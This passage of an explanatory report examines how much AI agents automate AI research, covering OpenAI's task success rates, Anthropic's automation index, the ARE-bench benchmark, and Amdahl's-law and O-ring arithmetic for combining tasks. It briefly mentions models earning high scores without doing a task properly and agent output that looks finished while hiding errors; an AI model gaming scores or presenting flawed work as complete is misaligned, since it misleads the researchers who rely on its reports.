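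Other results fit the experience view better. The agents received the same criticism round after round and did not change course. Kirgis and colleagues also mention an Epoch AI test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve. The researchers suspect that agents manage time badly because their training data comes from people, who work much more slowly. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, yet the agents in this study stopped as if they had no time left for improvements.

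The two views are compatible if developers can turn experience into training data. Published papers are a poor source because they mostly describe projects that worked. Records like the ones Anthropic used are more promising, since they include the wrong turns and show how each session ended. But a session lasts hours or days, while the value of a research question may take years to become clear. Developers have far fewer examples of choosing questions to train on, and the verdicts on those choices are less reliable, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed.

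Even the team that ran the study disagrees about the causes. Some coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into an early belief. These explanations suggest different remedies. Having a fresh copy of the model take over the project each day might help an agent that is locked in, but it would not help one that lacks good ideas.

It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of judgment. Anthropic argues that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. But it reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, so somebody still has to choose among them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is answering open-ended questions like theirs and how much is improving a score already chosen.

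## How AI agents' success varies across research tasks

Researchers at AI companies mostly ask agents for help in the middle of a project, for example to check that a training run is still healthy, repair a script or explain why two numbers disagree. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used records of their staff's work to estimate how much of their research is done by AI. OpenAI also estimated that agents finish between 25% and 79% of tasks alone, depending on the kind of task.

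### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI published a first report on agents' success at research tasks in September 2026 and a broader one on November 18. The September report describes the basic method. OpenAI takes sessions in which members of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, used coding agents. An AI classifier, itself an agent, judges whether the coding agent did what the person asked. OpenAI also estimates how long the task would have taken a person and uses this as a rough measure of difficulty.

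The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change them a lot. Suppose the classifier could determine the outcome of 60 tasks out of 100, and the agent succeeded in 46% of those, or about 28 tasks. The true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40 tasks.

Some failures may also look like successes. In the attention project, for example, the code ran without an error message despite its faulty mask. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

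The two reports also count human help differently. In the September report, a task could count as a success even if the researcher had stepped in. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, which was 13% in March for tasks of this length. If the reports otherwise counted in the same way, agents succeeded at more than 26% of these tasks in March when the researcher could help.

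### Success rates by task

The table combines OpenAI's rates for particular tasks with its rates for three broader categories. OpenAI highlights monitoring, launching and serving code in its introduction. The figures for technical questions and environments come from ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures for the broader categories come from TechRadar and cover August to October.

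| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

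An environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules used to train or test a model. Inference and serving code runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

The common summary of results like those on RE-Bench, that AI is good at coding, seems too coarse given these figures. Success rates for monitoring a training run and launching one differ by 44 percentage points, even though both involve commands, logs and settings on the same machines. The gap between communication and building infrastructure, which are less alike, is only 26 points.

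Success rates also vary within programming itself. The 43% probably covers the whole "build" phase of Epoch AI's task list, since the other two broad categories also match phases. If so, it is an average that includes environments at 29% and serving code at 25%, so agents must score above 43% on some other programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst programming tasks would then be more than 18 points, compared with 15 points between building and analysis.

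The low rates have several plausible causes. To launch a run, an agent has to get every path, permission and memory setting right, because one mistake can stop the job. An agent that builds an environment has to anticipate how a model might earn a high score without doing the task properly, which requires judgment as well as coding. Model-serving code has to be correct and fast while many people use it, and it must fit into a large body of private software. Agents are very good at speeding up small programs, but that is only part of this work.

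Task length may also explain some of the differences. Checking a run could take a person a few minutes, while a change to the serving software could take days. A fair comparison would use tasks of the same length in every row.

A high success rate doesn't make a task safe to hand over completely. At 79%, an agent fails at about one monitoring task in five, and a missed crash can waste days of computing time. But an agent that often fails can still be useful if its failures are easy to notice. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial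 ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). These choices were hypothetical, so they are better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

The evidence that agents help with technical questions is firmer and doesn't depend on an AI classifier. OpenAI's September report describes a fall in requests for help on one of the main internal support channels, with no sign that people had moved to another. Several teams that held office hours for struggling researchers had fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

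### The rise from March to October

Agents improved on both of the task lengths that OpenAI reported.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that better agents may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This selection effect can distort the trend in either direction. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of awkward ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 40%. If they then learn what agents do well and delegate four routine tasks for every awkward one, the rate rises to 52% with no change in the agents.

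If the agents then improved to 75% on routine tasks and 35% on awkward ones, researchers might respond by trusting them with four awkward tasks for every routine one. OpenAI would then measure an overall success rate of 43%, only 3 points higher than before, even though the agents had improved by 15 points on both kinds of task.

There is some evidence that people are making harder requests. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside and outside the company. Among outside users with personal accounts, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Part of this rise may come from heavier use, since someone who makes more requests is more likely to make at least one for a task that long. OpenAI's researchers may also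 have changed their habits differently from these users.

Researchers use agents much more than they did. According to ixbt.com, agents worked for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October. Infobae reports that this was 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use cost $2,400, up from about $600 in mid-August. With help so easy to get, researchers may also delegate work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an additional plot or a test of an unlikely explanation. An agent's success at such tasks is useful, but it doesn't replace human work.

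The rates from real work are low enough to cast doubt on some forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks imply. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, which fits the difference in agents' success between tuning a small program and writing serving code. But if researchers gave agents increasingly awkward tasks over those months, the trend in OpenAI's data would also understate the agents' progress.

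Epoch AI tested six current models on real tasks from its own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, according to the November 2026 result summarised in its *Our latest work*. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two leaders on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

### Who had the main ideas

For a September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens using Epoch AI's task list. In January, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

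Token counts are a poor measure of influence, though. In the attention project, a one-sentence suggestion to restore full attention in every fourth layer could matter more than a thousand lines of plotting code. For the November report, OpenAI therefore also asked researchers where the core ideas behind two of its models came from.

The pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had found key insights while they worked together. Another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for both models, although AI had helped carry them out.

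These accounts rely on memory, and credit for a jointly developed idea is often hard to divide. If an idea fails until somebody suggests a change, the change may deserve as much credit as the original idea. The accounts suggest that agents have begun to contribute ideas in one area, but don't show how much those ideas improved the model.

OpenAI's researchers also told the company that agents still have poor research taste. According to ixbt.com, the researchers consider themselves better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher was sure that their own judgment about which ideas deserve attention was better, but not at all sure that this would last.

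### Anthropic's index

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers give to agents. Anthropic tried to measure AI's part in all its research and development, including work that people still do themselves. It presented the result, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026.

Anthropic sampled work from its internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint reports that in August, 26% of the work was at level 4, where AI "leads" and a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. None was at level 5. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so over 64% must have been at level 3, where AI still needs close direction.

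Anthropic's 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks researchers gave to agents. If researchers gave agents 40% of their tasks, for example, and agents finished 46% of those without help, that would be only about 18% of all tasks. Anthropic's definition of "leads" is also looser, since it allows a person to supervise and correct the agent.

The scale's wide steps may exaggerate the speed of the change. If raters assign level 3 when an agent needs five corrections and level 4 when it needs two, a modest improvement could move a lot of work from level 3 to level 4 within a few months. The index would rise sharply, although the researchers' days might change only a little.

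The raters may also have missed some human work, because agents leave detailed logs of everything they do, whereas a researcher who spends an afternoon thinking about a strange result may leave no trace. They may have been too generous to Claude, or overlooked the kinds of mistake that Claude itself makes. If these biases stayed the same from February to August, the rise is more reliable than the 26% figure.

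Anthropic acknowledges some of these problems, including the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Both companies also chose what to publish about their own products.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a more basic objection. They consider the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does. For example, if agents wrote 900 tests that nobody would otherwise have written, while people did the same 100 tasks as before, AI's share would rise from 0 to 90% without saving anyone any time.

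### ARE-bench: requests from real projects

Researchers can avoid changes in delegation by collecting real requests and giving every model the same ones. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from recruited researchers' own sessions with agents. Each task starts at one request, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a paper. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the project's files as they were at that moment, including old drafts, failed attempts and files with misleading names. On average, the summary covers about 10 earlier requests and the project contains 41 files.

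Lin and colleagues wrote a checklist for each task, with about 16 items on average. Some items come directly from the request, and others are things a competent researcher would infer but that aren't in the agent's instructions. An item can't require a particular method, so any valid solution can pass. The team tested the judge that applies the checklists by giving it empty submissions and fabricated ones that only looked complete.

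An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every item. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest success rate at 66.2%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 56.9%. The other five models stayed below 40%. The share of individual items passed varied much less, with 13 percentage points between the best and worst models.

Small differences in success rates on single items can produce large differences in success rates on whole tasks. If an agent passed each of 16 items independently with probability *p*, it would pass all of them with probability *p*¹⁶, which is 67% when *p* is 0.975 but only 26% when *p* is 0.92. This model is rough because real failures tend to occur together, but it shows why an agent that gets nearly every item right can still leave most tasks unfinished.

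The models had particular trouble meeting requirements that came from a project's history. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each succeeded at about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the required deliverables and general good practice. When they also checked requirements from earlier requests and existing files, the rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%, respectively.

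In one task, an agent had to repair a program so that training could resume. Two attempts got it running again, with plausible losses and changing weights. One passed all 20 items, while the other passed 16 because it had changed the coordinates, the labels and part of the loss that the project's reference paper required. A researcher who checked only whether the program ran would have accepted both attempts and, with the second, unknowingly trained a different method.

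This may also explain why high scores on coding benchmarks don't carry over to ongoing projects. According to Lin and colleagues, the developer of Qwen3.8-Max reports a score of 93.0% on a version of PaperBench that grades only the code, without running it. On ARE-bench, the model succeeded at fewer than 40% of tasks.

Success also varies between the seven research stages in ARE-bench. Designing studies and executing experiments were among the three hardest stages for every model. Kimi K3 ranked third of seven models on code but last on writing, while Qwen3.8-Max ranked fourth overall but second on writing. With only 75 tasks in total, a few unusual ones could change these rankings. OpenAI's data suggest that seven stages are also too few, because launching a run and monitoring one have very different success rates but would both count as execution.

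ARE-bench has its own selection effects. Lin and colleagues kept only tasks of medium or high difficulty with clear goals and outcomes that a judge could check, which excludes many of the vaguest decisions in research. The requests also come from people who already used agents, so the benchmark can't measure how well agents would do on work these people kept for themselves.

### What else companies could measure

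Other measurements could fill some of these gaps. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Alan Chan, Ranay Padarath and colleagues propose 14 and argue that they are most useful together because each has its own weaknesses.

Randomised trials that compare people with AI would address selection most directly. A company could list a team's tasks for the next month and toss a coin to decide which ones agents may work on, so that researchers could not reserve the easy tasks for agents. Alan Chan and colleagues note that such trials take much more effort than staff surveys or standard tests. The trials would also miss tasks that people only think of because agents are available.

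Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether agents save work or replace it with checking. If agents wrote most of the code but researchers spent the saved hours looking for errors, agents could have a high success rate without saving researchers much time. A company could also re-examine old projects and count the defects that reviewers missed. This might show that some tasks OpenAI's classifier counted as successes were failures.

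Companies could also track how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions. This would measure AI's influence on planning better than token counts, because a decision about which model to train next may take only a few words.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that evidence on automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures. Some of the missing figures are commercially sensitive, so Alan Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

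## How the tasks combine, and why a broad tool can beat a faster narrow one

According to OpenAI's figures, AI agents finish some kinds of research task far more often than others. A tool that excels at one task may still do little for the whole project. How much it helps depends first on how the researcher divides their time between tasks.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time and task *i* takes a share *s*ᵢ of it. If a tool makes that task *f*ᵢ times as fast, the task now takes *s*ᵢ / *f*ᵢ. Adding up all the tasks gives the new length of the project, so the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

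1 / Σ(*s*ᵢ / *f*ᵢ).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Tasks that the tool doesn't help with have *f* = 1.

If coding takes 40% of the time in the attention project, a tool that codes ten times as fast cuts coding to 4% of the original total and leaves the other 60% unchanged. The project then takes 64% as long, so it is 1 / 0.64, or about 1.56, times as fast. The table compares this tool with two others and includes a project in which coding takes 80% of the time.

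| Tool | Coding takes 40% | Coding takes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Codes ten times as fast | 1.56 | 3.57 |
| Codes instantly | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Does every task twice as fast | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the first project, doubling the speed of every task saves more time than even a tool that makes coding instant. In the second, a tool that makes coding ten times faster saves far more time than doubling the speed of everything. These last two options save the same amount of time when coding takes up five-ninths of the project, or about 56%.

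This arithmetic underlies the coverage explanation, which holds that general-purpose models help more because they help with more of the work. The broad tool doesn't have to cover everything. If coding takes 40% of a project's time, a tool that doubles the speed of tasks taking up 72% of the time saves as much as one that makes coding ten times faster. Coverage has to be measured in time, because help with ten tiny tasks saves very little.

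The share of time each task takes also explains some of the disagreement among the researchers David Owen interviewed. One expected an agent to automate 60% of a project, which would make it up to 2.5 times as fast. Another's estimate was closer to saving three days out of 90, which would be a speed-up of only about 3%.

Each task's share of the project time changes as tools improve. With the tenfold tool, coding takes only 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6%, of the shorter project. A second tool that doubles the speed of everything else would have made the original project 1.43 times as fast, but it makes the shorter one 1.88 times as fast. Each improvement to coding therefore raises the value of help with the other tasks.

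In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to the algorithms that researchers produce. If the computation needed for training is the sum of what two processes use, and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the other soon accounts for nearly all of it. They expect spurts of rapid progress that stall unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

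People disagree about whether such bottlenecks last. In 2025, CSET held a workshop on automated AI research and found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how research would progress. In one, the tasks that AI can't do keep overall progress at a manageable pace. In another, faster progress soon leads to AI that can do those tasks too. In a third, research keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. The arithmetic of Amdahl's law is correct in all three cases, but it takes the list of tasks and their shares as given.

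### Waiting for experiments

A tool that doubles the speed of every task would also have to halve the time that experiments take to run, which an assistant that reads, writes and calculates can't do directly. Suppose the attention project takes two weeks, including four days of training the models. A tool that doubles the speed of everything else saves five days, making the project 1.56 times as fast. If coding takes 40% of the two weeks, the tenfold coding tool also saves about five days, so the broader tool is no better.

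At large companies, waiting for computing power may slow research more than any limit on people's time. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined 30 AI copies replacing each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power for experiments grew at its usual rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit. They guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, even though the amount of thinking had increased 900-fold.

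By Amdahl's law, a 900-fold speed-up of everything except experiments would produce these totals if experiments originally took about 5% to 50% of the time. This wide range reflects the five interviewees' uncertainty. The interviews took place in March 2024, and Forethought found the participants through its own contacts.

### When every step has to succeed

Speed is no use if the result is wrong, and a tool that is better at most steps of a study can still be less likely to complete it. Suppose a study has five steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent. A broad tool that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the study with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A narrow tool that succeeds 99% of the time on four steps but 50% of the time on the fifth completes it with probability 0.99⁴ × 0.5, or 48%.

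Economists call this the O-ring argument, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Kremer built an economic model on the idea in 1993. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's description, in which the failure of any one step makes the entire process fail. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas applies the argument to jobs such as programming, where code that only partly works isn't good enough.

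Failures in research are often not independent. An agent that misunderstands the question at the start may fail at every later step for the same reason. The broad tool would complete the study 90% of the time if all its failures came in the same attempts, and 50% of the time if they never coincided. The uneven tool's weak step limits it to at most 50% under any pattern of failures. So in this example, the broad tool's advantage doesn't depend on failures being independent, although the size of that advantage does.

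A later step can also reveal an earlier mistake. In the attention project, the researcher noticed the implausible loss in the trial run, so the faulty mask didn't ruin the study. The simple product is too pessimistic when people or programs can catch errors and go back to fix them.

The comparison changes more if the researcher does the weak step herself. If she succeeds at it 95% of the time, she and the uneven tool complete the study 91% of the time. If she instead takes over one of the broad tool's steps, she and the broad tool complete it only 62% of the time. The O-ring argument therefore supports choosing breadth mainly when a tool has to work alone.

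Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the rest and can do them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much a company gains from automating another, and the company may profit from automating several tasks together even when it would not profit from automating just one. They argue that forecasts that average automation risk across a job's tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

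### Replacing one kind of work with another

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. In practice, a researcher with a fast coding tool can try twenty window lengths instead of thinking hard about which one to choose. Economists describe this flexibility with a constant-elasticity formula. Let *C* be the amount of code she produces and *R* the amount of everything else, both measured relative to what she produced before she had the tool. Her research output is then

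*Y* = [β*C*^ρ + (1 − β)*R*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here β is the share of time that coding took before the tool, and σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When σ is close to 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of the rest. When σ is large, one can largely stand in for the other. If a tool makes coding *g* times as fast and the researcher divides her time in the best way, her output rises by a factor of

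*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, its limiting value is *g*^β. The table uses the earlier project, in which coding takes 40% of the time.

| σ | Tenfold coding tool | Tool that doubles every speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.60 | 2.00 |

The narrow tool overtakes the broad one when σ is about 0.6, so which tool is better depends on how flexible research is as well as on how long each task takes.

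The researchers Forethought interviewed described both possibilities. Small experiments usually take longer to program than to run, so faster coding would let people test many more ideas. But some methods work only at large scale, and small experiments can't replace large ones for testing them. One participant's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2. Researchers also still have to decide what to measure, however many experiments they run. In the attention project, twenty more comparisons of average loss would not have shown the researcher that her windowed model had poor recall.

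Measurements of σ are scarce and hard to trust. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it for a related pair of inputs, computing power and researchers' labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so the rate at which companies shifted from labour to computing should show how well one replaces the other.

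Their basic model gave σ = 2.58, which would make the two inputs good substitutes. When they accounted for experiments needing more computing as the best models get larger, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments. The analysis has only 27 data points and assumes that all four companies always spent a third as much computing on research as on training. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model, simply assumes that σ is between 0 and 1 for AI research tasks.

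### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Merging means adding finished code to a shared project. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the resulting increase in a researcher's output, known as the uplift.

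Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI helps only with coding, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. With σ = 1, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. The uplift hardly changed when he varied σ, because he started from the amount of code people produced, not the speed at which they produced it.

| σ | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
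|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Producing eight times as much code requires a larger speed-up if code and other work are poor substitutes, because researchers will then spend less time coding instead of more. If neither can replace the other (σ = 0), an eightfold rise in code is impossible. Researchers who used to spend half their time on other work can at most double that work, even if coding takes no time, so they would need only twice as much code. Kwa considers a σ below 0.5 implausible because it would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast.

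The estimate is more sensitive to the first assumption, that coding takes 50% of the time. Kwa chose that figure because it was roughly the median answer when he asked people, and he says a thorough analysis should vary it. At σ = 1, the uplift would be 2.30 if coding took 40% of the time and 1.87 if it took 30%.

The value of the extra code is even less certain. Kwa calculates that if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough figure from an earlier METR trial, the uplift falls to about 2. People may also write code they wouldn't have written without AI, such as a web page for viewing an agent's progress. In an update on its studies of software developers, METR (2026) warned that some participants had switched to tasks that suit AI, so the time they saved may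 not equal the value they gained.

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, which he describes as an opinion that others at METR do not share. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one number. Rush suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that about half the code might have very little value. The real increase in code would then be about 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 in Kwa's formula. The two disagree mainly about what the new code is worth, which people inside Anthropic could investigate by checking how much of it anyone uses.

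AI progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so making researchers 2.83 times as productive speeds it up by less than that. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, to convert this uplift into a 1.77-fold speed-up of research and development. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress.

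The coverage explanation depends on how much tasks other than coding add, and in this calculation they add little. If AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the uplift at σ = 1 would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, or by about 14%. The 1.3 is only an illustration, and the median gain of 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey may point to more help outside coding. Still, if Kwa's assumptions are roughly right, most of the benefit comes from coding, and a good enough coding tool could provide it. Whether a model trained only on code could be that good depends on transfer rather than coverage.

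### The cost of hand-offs

A set of narrow tools could cover a whole project, but somebody has to pass the work from one to the next. Suppose the researcher in the attention project used separate tools for searching papers, writing code and analysing results. The coding tool would receive a request for a 256-token mask without the reason for the experiment, so it could not suggest the recall test. The analysis tool would receive ten final losses but no record that the loss in one run had jumped and recovered. To avoid this, she would have to explain the background each time and know which parts of it mattered.

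Suppose the project takes 80 working hours, and the narrow tools make every task three times as fast but require 20 hand-offs of half an hour each. The project then takes 80/3 + 10, or about 37 hours. One broad tool that is only 2.5 times as fast but needs no hand-offs would finish it in 32 hours. If the narrow tools became ten times as fast, the project would take 18 hours, 10 of them spent on hand-offs. By Amdahl's law, hand-offs take up a larger share of the total time as the tools get faster.

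Hand-offs also create extra checks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a worker who can either check each step that AI does or let it do several in a row and check only the final output. If checking the output takes time *t* and the steps succeed independently with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the worker can expect to spend

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …)

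on the whole chain, because she repeats it until the output passes.

In one of their examples, AI succeeds at three steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the worker picks the quicker option for each step separately, she does the first two herself and gives AI the third, which takes 35.4 units of time in total. If AI does all three and she checks only the final result, each attempt takes her 4 units, so she needs 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6, on average. AI should therefore do the middle step too, even though it usually fails and she is better at it, because if she did that step herself, she could no longer check AI's work just once at the end.

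The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, using AI isn't worthwhile and the work takes 28 units. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, it can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24. Two tools with equal coverage may therefore save different amounts of time.

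These examples assume that attempts by AI take no time or money and that the final check catches every mistake. The second assumption is often false in research. A worker who checked only the final plots might never learn that the mask was wrong, whereas a check between coding and training could have found the error. Some hand-offs are worth the time they take because they give somebody a reason to check the work.

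Demirer and colleagues also compared their model with data on which tasks people use AI for. AI did neighbouring steps far more often than expected by chance, and it did a smaller share of the work in workflows where the steps suited to it were more scattered. Both results fit the idea that breaks between AI steps add work, but the evidence is indirect. It covers ordinary occupations and business processes, and the study didn't time hand-offs. A direct test could give two groups of researchers the same model and make one group start a new session at every phase of the project, with only a written summary. Any difference between the groups would then come from lost context.

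*How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off for people and machines in general. Some can solve a wider range of problems, while others work faster. Dividing the work into small steps makes it possible to use the fast specialists, but each division has a cost.

A good interface can make it very easy to pass work between tools. Ordinary software can transfer files in a fraction of a second, so a chain of tasks doesn't have to run on a single model, but each file must contain everything the next step needs. For the fast attention routine, the rule for the window, the input and output formats, and a set of correctness tests fit on one page, and a specialised tool could produce the routine from that page without knowing why anyone wanted it. Deciding whether poor recall at 2,000 tokens is a serious problem requires knowing who will use the model and for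 what, which is much harder to put in a file.

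## Whether training on many subjects improves research skill

A broad tool can save a researcher time by helping with more of the project and needing fewer hand-offs, even if there is no transfer between its skills. A model could be good at debugging, statistics and literature search because developers trained it on all three, without training in one improving its performance in the others.

Whether skills transfer between subjects matters to anyone who wants to build a narrower research tool. If nothing transfers from law, medicine and poetry, a developer could leave them out without losing anything a machine-learning researcher needs, but enough transfer would make the narrower model worse even at machine learning. Transfer also matters for research judgment. Developers have few reliable examples of well-chosen questions to train on, so much of a model's skill at choosing them may have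 to come from training on other things.

### A test for transfer

To measure transfer, an experimenter trains a model on subject A alone and tests it on subject B. It isn't enough to compare the result with the model's score before training, because more training of almost any sort might help. The experimenter also needs a control, which is a copy of the same model that gets the same amount of computation on unrelated material. If *s*(X) is the score on subject B after training on X, the transfer from A to B is

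*s*(A) − *s*(control).

For example, a model might fix 40% of the bugs in a test at the start, 46% after training on mathematics, and 44% after the same amount of training on ordinary text. Mathematics has then contributed only 2 of the 6 points gained, since ordinary text would have added the other 4. If training on mathematics had instead lowered the score to 35%, that would be interference, where training on one subject makes a model worse at another.

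Suppose another copy is trained directly on debugging with the same amount of computation and reaches 60%. That is 16 points above the control, eight times the gain from mathematics. Transfer can therefore be real without being a good reason to train broadly. Broad training improves a skill only if the other subjects contribute more than the model loses by practising that skill less.

Two other effects are easy to mistake for transfer. The training material for A may contain some of B, as when a mathematics textbook includes programs. Training may also teach the model to answer in the format the test requires, which raises the score without any new ability.

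### Adding code to pretraining

People often credit training on code with making models better at other things. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) summarises the usual explanation that code is logically consistent, builds large structures out of small ones and is less ambiguous than ordinary language. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) and *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) examine whether including code in pretraining has this effect.

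In any such study, the experimenter has to decide whether to add code to the text or replace some of the text with code. Suppose a text-only model trains on 100 billion tokens. If a second model trains on the same text plus 25 billion tokens of code, it gets a quarter more training, so a better score might come from the extra computation. If the code replaces 25 billion tokens of text, the computation is equal, but the second model trains on a quarter less text. That could weaken its general knowledge and hide a real benefit of the code. Running both versions gives a range for the effect.

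Later experiments test the possible causes separately. For *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers wrote matching sets of training examples in ordinary language and in ten programming languages. They then altered the code in controlled ways, such as removing whitespace or shuffling comments, and fine-tuned models from five families on each version. If a model learns just as much from code with shuffled comments, the comments can't have caused the improvement.

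The experiment in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) also removes the subject matter. One model starts language training from random weights, and another starts from weights already trained on abstract, procedural data. Both then train on the same text in the same way, with about 20 tokens per weight. Any consistent difference between them must come from the starting weights, and world knowledge can't explain it because the abstract data contain none.

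Designs like these can show whether structure learned from one kind of data helps with another. They provide much less evidence about research skill, because the tests consist of short-answer questions, mathematics and programming problems.

### How much pretraining subjects should share

The Apple study *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring transfer between topics. The researchers sorted a large collection of web pages into 16 groups by content. They trained one model on all the groups, then made 16 copies and continued training each on a single group. A simple program sends each question to the copy whose group matches it most closely.

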